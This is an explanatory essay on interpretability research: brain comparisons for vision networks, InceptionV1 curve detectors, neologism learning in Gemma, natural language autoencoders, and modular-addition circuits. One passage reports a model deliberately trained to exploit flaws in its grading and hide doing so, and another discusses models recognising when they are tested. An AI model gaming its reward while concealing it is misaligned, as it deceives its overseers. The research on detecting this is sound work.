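Researchers disagreed sharply about these scores in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that deep networks are poor models of human vision. Many researchers replied, and Bowers and his co-authors answered them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

Many of the critics point out that only deep networks can recognise objects in photographs about as well as people. They think any serious model of vision must be able to process images. Bradley Love and Robert Mok compare the alternatives to the toy models once built for toy problems. They also cite an experiment in which Love's laboratory replaced the activations in one layer of an image network with brain activity recorded from people looking at the same pictures. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, and Love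 and Mok take this as evidence that the network's representations correspond to the brain's.

Bowers and colleagues answer that the network's accuracy in that experiment fell from about 80 per cent to less than 10, and in a second version from about 58 per cent to less than 2. They add that the mapping could have turned information about shape in the brain activity into the textures that the network uses. They also cite Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that networks predicted brain activity much less well for pictures of unfamiliar objects. They make a similar complaint about research on language. One group reported that language models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences, but in three of its four datasets only 4 to 10 per cent of the total variation was explainable. The models also predicted activity in areas that do not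 process language.

*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), one of the replies to Bowers and colleagues, partly agrees with them. It describes a network that used the grass in a photograph to recognise a hare, while people looked almost exclusively at the animal's head. It also reports that as networks became more accurate, the parts of an image they relied on began to differ more from the parts people rely on. But it attributes the problem to training data and learning algorithms, whereas it says Bowers and colleagues blame the architecture.

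However, using the background does not always make a network different from the brain. A later paper by Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers claimed that backgrounds account for too much of the networks' success in predicting the inferior temporal cortex. Feather and colleagues point out in reply that this area responds to more than an object's category, including its background.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Bowers and colleagues support further research on deep networks and accept some successes. In one controlled study, networks trained without labels misjudged how glossy a surface was in the same way as people, while networks trained with labels did not. The main dispute is over how much prediction is worth without an experiment that tests the reason for it. If the aim is to learn how a network works, Bowers and colleagues have the better argument, because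 even a score of 100 per cent would not show how the network arrived at its predictions. Their critics are right that a model which handles only simple drawings may leave out whatever makes photographs difficult. Most of the networks in the exchange are now old, but researchers would still need to rule out other reasons for a high score in newer, more human-like ones.

### Curve detectors

Research from 2020 and 2021 on InceptionV1, a much smaller network than today's language models, lets us separate what a comparison with the brain contributed from what came from the network itself. Ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers respond to curved lines and edges. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover most of the full circle of orientations. The network was trained only to sort photographs into categories, not to detect curves.

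The comparison gave researchers an idea of what they might find. Biologists had long known about cells that prefer a certain orientation, and according to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), they had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. It also supplied experiments. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, and describe three of them as classic methods from visual neuroscience:

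- *Dataset examples*: they looked at which photographs activate a neuron, both strongly and weakly.
- *Synthetic examples*: they drew curves with different angles, sizes and backgrounds.
- *Tuning*: they rotated an image and recorded how the response changed. As one neuron's activation falls, that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.

They also thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, who had pressed them in 2019 about tuning curves and about studying neurons in families.

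These methods settled doubts about what the neurons detect. Many of the photographs that most activate one of the ten neurons show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that a simple drawing of a curve could raise its activation to 24 standard deviations above the average. It responded less to angles made of two straight lines, and its response increased as the researchers rounded the corner. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total activation. The team attributes the rest to noise and to sorting mistakes, since some of the other images contained faint curves.

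All of this evidence concerns what activates the neurons. It supports the label "curve detector" far better than a few examples would, but it does not show how the network finds a curve. To learn that, Olah and colleagues examined the weights. Each curve detector receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the earlier and later detectors respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. When they respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore checks each point along its curve for a short piece of that curve.

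Suppose the curve passes through five squares of the grid. In each, the earlier detector for the same orientation has a weight of 2, and the one for the opposite orientation has a weight of −1. (The real weights vary more.) If an image contains the whole curve, and each matching detector has an activation of 1, the later neuron receives 5 × 2 = 10. If only one square contains a matching piece, it receives 2. If three squares contain pieces that bend the opposite way, it receives −3, which ReLU turns into zero.

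The earlier curve detectors are themselves built from detectors for lines and edges. To test whether they understood this chain, the researchers wrote a version of it by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that one of the researchers set the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the original network. This was feasible because the detectors for different orientations are nearly rotated copies of one another, which by Shah's account reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

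The copy handled changes in colour and texture less well than the original. The explanation therefore covers the geometry of curve detection but not everything that makes it work on photographs. No comparison with the brain had revealed this gap.

The neurons also respond a little to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues mention weak evidence for the same effect in monkeys, where a similar pattern strongly activated a cell in V4. The parallel makes the effect more interesting but doesn't explain it. One of several possible explanations comes from the connections between layers. A line detector has to distinguish lines from repeating textures, and responding to perpendicular lines may be an easy way to do this with the neurons available. The researchers did not settle which explanation is right.

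A recent study has changed the picture of the ten neurons. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are groups of directions. A single group of 16 directions responded to curves of every orientation, while each neuron or ordinary autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. As a drawn curve rotates through an angle θ, the group's activity traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues describe the loop as a sum of waves:

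activity = wave in θ + wave in 2θ + wave in 3θ + …

The first wave accounts for 59 per cent of the variation, the second for 18 and the third for 12. The second wave has the same value at opposite orientations, because adding 180 degrees to θ adds 360 degrees to 2θ. They conclude that neurons which respond to both a curve and its opposite are using this second wave. On this account, the ten detectors are partial views of one continuous representation of orientation. The finding describes the network's activations, so showing that later layers use all of the waves would require another experiment.

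### Neuron, attention and memory

Some comparisons with the brain are so familiar that people no longer notice them. In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre describe how researchers in a new science borrow words from neighbouring fields. AI researchers took over words for minds and brains, while brain scientists took over words for computers. As a result, people describe computers as if they had psychological properties and brains as if they were biological computers. Floridi and Nobre warn that this borrowing causes confusion as well as supplying metaphors. It is circular to explain a network by saying that it "stores a memory" and then explain memory by saying that the brain "stores information".

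The word "neuron" carries the least risk, because everyone can check the definition. An artificial neuron lacks the branching shape of a brain cell and the timing of its pulses. Whittington and Dorrell argue that models without these details still predict a surprising amount about single brain cells, so the omission matters only for some questions.

The word "attention" can mislead more easily. A person who attends to one conversation at a party tends to miss the others, but many attention heads work side by side on the same token. The proportions that a head computes must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, so a large proportion need not mark something important. A previous-token head attends one position back whatever the text says. A reader could work out most of these properties from the formula alone, but would expect few of them from knowing how human attention works.

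"Memory" in a language model can mean facts that training has fixed in the weights, the text of the current prompt, or notes that a program saves and adds to a later prompt. The words of a prompt stay unchanged while the model writes its answer, even if the model uses them poorly, whereas the comparison with human memory suggests that old items fade. Deleting the saved notes would remove one kind of memory and leave the weights untouched. Saying "weights", "prompt" or "saved notes" instead of "memory" makes it clear which experiment would test a claim.

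Floridi and Nobre are optimistic that technical words lose their misleading associations as knowledge advances. This seems likely for researchers who work with the formulas every day, but less likely for people who see the words only in the news.

### A test for comparisons

A comparison with the brain adds to the understanding of a network when it predicts something about the network's computation that researchers then confirm in the weights or by intervening on the network. The prediction must be falsifiable and go beyond the similarity that suggested the comparison. A comparison that fails this test can still be a useful source of experiments or ideas.

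The same test can also start with a feature found in a network and look for it in brains. InceptionV1 also has *high-low frequency detectors*, which respond when an image has fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Researchers had not expected them. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some neuroscientists considered them candidates to look for in brains, and that finding in biology a feature first discovered in a network would be extremely strong evidence that networks and brains arrive at the same solutions.

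Fel and colleagues liken the waves in the curve representation to the way early visual areas of the brain represent orientation. Later in the visual system, cells in V4 respond to the combination of how sharply an outline bends and where on the object the bend is. Fel and colleagues predict that, if the likeness continues, deeper layers of the network should contain a group of directions that represents both properties together. Researchers could search for such a group with drawn shapes, then change only the part of the activations that represents the bend's position. Later layers should respond as if the bend had moved to another part of the object. If they did not, the comparison would still hold for the early layers but would not be a good guide to the deeper ones.

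## Concepts for which people have no word

Comparing a network with the brain can only lead researchers to mechanisms that someone has already thought of. A network may also rely on patterns that nobody has noticed and that have no familiar name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need to invent words for such patterns to understand AI systems.

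### The argument for new words

The argument has four steps:

1. People and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. Existing words name human concepts.
3. Existing words therefore do not quite fit what a network represents.
4. People therefore need new words, or *neologisms*.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and neural networks have different concepts, and they illustrate this assumption without trying to prove it. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had missed. A surprising move could also come from searching through many continuations, without any new concept.

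Language models are a harder case for the argument because they learn from human writing, which should push them towards human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect the remaining differences between the models' concepts and ours to disappear as models improve. They argue that a meaningless change to a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically, and that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap again. Text also contains many regularities that people never name, such as the words containing "coff".

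In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the neuron follows the human idea of sentiment. An unfamiliar word would remind them to check, which is also why McDermott wanted programmers to call a loop G0034. However, people often give old words new meanings, as they did when they called some computer programs "viruses". If everyone learned the new meaning of "sentiment", it would be as useful as an invented word.

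One objection to the fourth step is that people can combine old words into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't prove the claim in the paper's title that understanding is impossible without them. The argument is stronger under Wilkenfeld's definition, which counts the shortness of a representation as part of understanding.

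A new word also lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and add that a useful word must name something just beyond what its users already know. It must also be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

### Patterns that people had missed

An earlier result from chess is good evidence that a machine can have a concept that people lack but can learn. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and chose positions that illustrated them. They showed these positions to four grandmasters who had won world championship titles, and all four became better at solving them.

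The study had only four players, and practice could account for some of their improvement. The players learned from examples, which suggests that people can pick up a concept before it has a name. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. That same year Been Kim, who co-wrote it, used it with Hewitt and Geirhos to argue for new words.

Image classifiers provide older evidence of patterns that people cannot see. A tiny change to a photograph of a dog, invisible to a person, can make a classifier label it a cat. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of photographs in this way and gave each one the label that the classifier now produced. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct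 labels. It classified about 63 per cent of them correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows.

In a published discussion of the paper later that year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed invisible changes that fool a classifier without containing any such useful pattern. Some of these errors are therefore simply defects, but the original experiment still shows that useful invisible patterns exist. The chess and image studies did not examine language models, so they support the first step of the argument only for systems that learn from something other than human language.

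### Teaching a model a new word

A language model has a starting vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's *embedding*. To teach a model a word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token with a new embedding e and keep every other weight fixed. They write prompts containing the word and pair each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training then looks for

the e that minimises the average of loss(prompt, preferred response, rejected response)

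Because only e changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

In the first experiment, Gemma, a Google model, received requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", with a new word in place of "ensure". On questions outside the training set, Gemma's responses were never the requested length with the ordinary wording, but often were with the new word.

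The researchers used another word to request variety, and tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69 per cent chance of finding the right number within ten attempts. Gemma usually guesses 5 or 7, so even after 100 attempts its chance is only about 20 per cent. The new word raised this substantially.

The researchers used these two words to teach the model ideas that people already had. To learn an idea from the model instead, they trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Gemma's average ratings for the two kinds of response were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4.

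Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a model what its new words meant. They taught a small version of Gemma seven words, for properties such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. The training contained no definitions, yet Gemma described wrong answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word and measured

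share of the gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

| In the prompt | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The best synonym Gemma gave | 39% |
| The first synonym Gemma gave | 25% |

A larger model wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. These descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, which supports the reply that old words are enough if people use more of them. But the researchers had chosen properties that are easy to describe in English. They also tested a more alien property, which a response has if a stronger model assigns it a higher probability than a reference response. When the prompt used a new word for this property, 67 per cent of Gemma's responses had it, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained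 five examples instead.

Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same word cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. An ordinary English word can therefore affect models in a way that its meaning for people would not suggest, and anyone who relies on a model's description of its own workings has to allow for this.

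### Whether networks consist of nameable features

New words for a network's parts would be most useful if the network consisted of parts that each deserve a word. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay on the Alignment Forum, Lewis Smith questions whether it does. A weak version of the feature hypothesis, that networks represent some properties as directions in their activations, has plenty of support. According to the strong version, everything a network computes is made up of features with definite meanings, so a complete list of the features and their connections would explain the network.

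An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong version could fail. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, but no part of the program contained such a rule. The tendency came from many parts working together, so someone searching for a "queen out early" feature would not have found one.

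The evidence from real networks is mixed. Fel and colleagues found that ten curve detectors were partial views of one continuous representation, so giving them ten separate names seems arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer that a continuous representation is just a larger feature, and that today's autoencoders may be poor at finding the right features. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect an endless supply of concepts to understand in a language model, "not a finite set of features".

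The trained words do not depend on the strong hypothesis. A word for brevity works if it makes responses short, even if no single direction in the network represents brevity. For the same reason, the word does not show where or how the network produces short responses.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can also keep the existing vocabulary and have a language model describe an activation in sentences. An older method, the *logit lens*, uses single tokens. It treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest logits (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions about an activation placed in their prompt. Researchers train them on activations for which they already know some of the answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues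 (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the answers are often vague or invented. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activation and answer from that.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for a similar problem. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better method got 64 per cent right with activations from Llama 3. The same model also got 64 per cent right when given only the text. The team then trained a model on facts about invented people. When a second model that had never seen those facts described the first model's activations, both methods scored zero.

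In the reverse test, only the describing model had information about the invented people. It should have had nothing to report, but it gave the "right" answer to between 12 and 50 per cent of the questions, depending on the topic and method. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each topic had at most ten possible answers. The rest suggest that the describing model was using its own information.

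*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model they want to study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short passages about it.
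2. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer match.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each activation, Claude read the passage leading up to it and guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of these texts.

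They measure the match by the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The initial training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the full method reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

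### Evidence that the sentences are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the sentences and observed the effect, because a good reconstruction does not show that the sentences are true. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a rhyme about a starving rabbit. The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description, using "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation, the model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

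The descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

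Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but does not report well. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so other readers could get the information from the text.

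### Sentences about things that are not there

Many claims in these descriptions have no basis in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models, and found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. When a similar autoencoder that the team trained described a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description contained three other names, including Kristopher Ellis. An unsupported claim could still be true of the activation, for example if the model has planned a word it has not yet written, but that can hardly explain the wrong names.

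A false sentence can still be useful to the reconstructor. For example, "His real name is Kristopher Ellis" correctly indicates that the text is giving someone's real name. Language models given only the descriptions from the four released autoencoders could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own autoencoders.

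Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, began training an autoencoder with deliberately bad descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. With the usual starting descriptions, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training. It is uncertain whether this would happen with larger models, but the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction does not require true sentences.

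Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason for this. Consider the description "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation, so the second half, which is what a person wants to know, could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. They also criticise the promise in Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), to turn "Claude's thoughts into text".

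Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Their experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence, because they test the model's behaviour. In one, a prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about rewards.

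The same doubt affects claims that a model knows someone is testing it. Descriptions mention tests more often when the model is being tested, and less often when researchers make the prompt more realistic. An activation that only reflected how artificial the prompt sounds would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need prompts that sound artificial but clearly come from real users, and realistic prompts that the model has other reasons to treat as tests.

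Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded claims the text supported and penalised claims it contradicted. Accuracy rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. The descriptions less often included information about a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even while reconstruction kept improving.

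These descriptions help with some tasks but not others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in its grading and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether tools that read activations help an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. They found that the tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

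That result matters for any definition of understanding that requires prediction. A description also covers only what an activation contains at one point in the network. Even if Opus 4.6 does represent "rabbit" in advance at the end of a line, researchers would still have to find out which heads and layers selected the rhyme and how later layers build a sentence that ends with it.

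## A small network explained several times: modular addition

Researchers have tried to write down every step a trained network takes to do modular addition. Anyone can do the task by hand, and the network gets every answer right, yet researchers have revised the explanation several times since 2023.

The task is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as

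(9 + 5) mod 12 = 2

and call 12 the *modulus*. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, both smaller than a modulus p, and produces a logit for every possible answer c. Most experiments use a prime number for p, such as 59 or 113. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check all of them. The numbers are only tokens to the network. Nothing in the token for 5 indicates that it comes after 4, so the network has to work out their order from examples.

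### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113. It quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late success *grokking*, and modular addition is a standard task for studying it (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

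When Nanda and colleagues examined the embeddings, they found waves. The network had placed the numbers on circles, with number a at the angle ωa, where

ω = 360° × k / p

and k is a whole number called the *frequency*. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour takes up 30 degrees. They proposed that the network then works in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), and b into the point (cos ωb, sin ωb).
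2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the point at the angle ω(a + b).
3. The last weights give each answer c the logit cos(ω(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all others.

The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(ωa + ωb) = cos ωa × cos ωb − sin ωa × sin ωb

sin(ωa + ωb) = sin ωa × cos ωb + cos ωa × sin ωb

For 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, the angles are 270° and 150°, and the points are (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5). The identities give

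cosine of the sum: 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum: (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The point (0.5, 0.866) lies at 60°, which is the position of 2.

The logit of 2 is then 1, but the logits of 1 and 3 are 0.87, so the correct answer is only slightly ahead. Adding a second wave with k = 5 widens the gap. Each hour takes up 150 degrees on this wave, which gives 1 and 3 a value of −0.87. The sum of the two waves is 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The trained network did the same with five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle for frequency 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.990 on the circle for frequency 35.

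The evidence for this account was strong by the standards of the field. A sum of five such waves explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while keeping only those frequencies reduced its loss by 70 per cent. Four more training runs gave similar results with different sets of frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study grokking. They tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still performed poorly on new pairs. Its performance improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

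Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had managed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but their explanation of the second step had a gap. The identities multiply a cosine of a by a cosine of b, whereas an MLP layer with ReLU can only add up its inputs and set negative results to zero. Attention heads can multiply, because they multiply their values by proportions that also depend on the input, and two of the four heads did so. In the MLP layer, 433 of the 512 neurons had activations close to a formula that contains such products, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons produced them.

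### The clock and the pizza

If multiplication happens in the attention heads, a network whose heads cannot multiply should need another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with p = 59. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose heads always gave both numbers the same weight, and both networks learned the task. The researchers called the three-step method above the *clock* algorithm and concluded that the second network used a different one, which they called the *pizza* algorithm.

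The pizza algorithm starts with the same points on a circle but averages them. For 9 + 5 the average is

((0 − 0.866)/2, (−1 + 0.5)/2) = (−0.433, −0.25)

This point lies inside the circle, 0.5 from the centre, at an angle of 210°, halfway between 150° and 270°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the circle. The average for 1 + 1 lies at 30° and the average for 9 + 5 lies at 210°, but both angles double to 60°, because 420° is 60° plus a full turn. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name "pizza" comes from.

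A network can double an angle approximately without multiplying anything, because for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The vertical bars mean that a minus sign is dropped, and two ReLU neurons can do this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The distance of the average from the centre also affects the logits, which become

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's formula. The distance is 0.5 for 9 and 5, but zero for 9 and 3, which lie opposite each other. It is also zero for 8 and 2, although their sum is different from that of 9 and 3. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. Using several circles makes up for this, because different pairs are nearly opposite on each one. One circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy, and the three main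 circles together gave 99.7 per cent.

The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. In a pizza network, the logit of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b, but in a clock network it should not. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score they called *distance irrelevance*, which is low for pizzas and high for clocks. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula 75 per cent.

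Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. As the setting varied, the networks switched from one algorithm to the other at a fairly sharp point, which depended on their width. Some seemed to combine both. Only about a third of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

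They also looked inside the MLP layers. In one pizza network, they wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons that served a single circle and plotted the combined output, which was close to a wave at double the angle. This confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but it did not explain why 44 irregular sets of weights add up to such a regular result.

### One rectangle per neuron

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the reason in a pattern across the neurons of a pizza network with p = 59. Each neuron activates most when the average of the two points lies in its preferred direction, and it most raises the logits of answers near its answer angle. The answer angle (the paper's "output phase") is almost exactly twice the angle of the preferred direction (the "input phase").

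Eight neurons are enough to see how this doubles an angle. Suppose that their preferred directions are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Each neuron has the activation

ReLU(distance from the centre × cos(direction of the average − preferred direction))

and adds this activation times cos(angle of c − answer angle) to the logit of answer c. For 9 + 5, the distance is 0.5 and the direction is 210°, so four neurons are active:

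| Preferred direction | Activation | Answer angle | Added to the logit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135° | 0.129 | 270° | −0.112 |
| 180° | 0.433 | 0° | 0.217 |
| 225° | 0.483 | 90° | 0.418 |
| 270° | 0.250 | 180° | −0.125 |

The highest logit is 0.398, for 2, followed by 0.354 for 3 and 0.335 for 1. None of the four neurons has an answer angle of 60°, and only their sum points towards 2. These eight neurons compute the same thing as the formula with absolute values, which uses four of them for the cosine and four for the sine.

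With more neurons, the sum comes closer to the area under a smooth curve. In calculus, people estimate such an area, called an *integral*, by filling it with thin rectangles and adding them up. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The curve belongs to this identity, where φ stands for a neuron's input phase and the angles are in radians, so that a full turn is 2π:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(ω(a + b − c))

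The integral runs over a full turn, from −π to π. To see why the identity holds, measure φ from the direction of the average instead. The part that depends on a, b and c can then move outside the integral, which leaves

cos(ω(a + b − c)) × ∫ cos θ × cos 2θ dθ

where θ runs only from −π/2 to π/2, because ReLU cuts off the rest. This last integral is 2/3. There is also a term with a sine, but its positive and negative halves cancel.

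In the example, the distance of 0.5 multiplies both sides, so the exact value for the answer 2 is 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.333. The eight rectangles, each π/4 wide, have a total area of 0.398 × π/4 ≈ 0.312, which is about 6 per cent too small. The trained network had 512 neurons for four main frequencies, and its errors were between 3 and 5 per cent.

Unlike a check of every case, the identity explains why the phases double and why the neurons should spread around the circle. Yip and colleagues also used it to prove, from the weights alone, an upper limit on the error, a method discussed in a later section. The proved limits were 48 to 70 per cent, far above the real errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the unevenly spaced rectangles compensate for one another.

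The team trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions. Of the 100, 78 followed the doubling rule closely at all of their main frequencies, but only 54 had roughly even spacing by the team's measure. The rectangles were still accurate to within 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies in these networks. Most such networks therefore seem to perform numerical integration, though often without all of these regularities.

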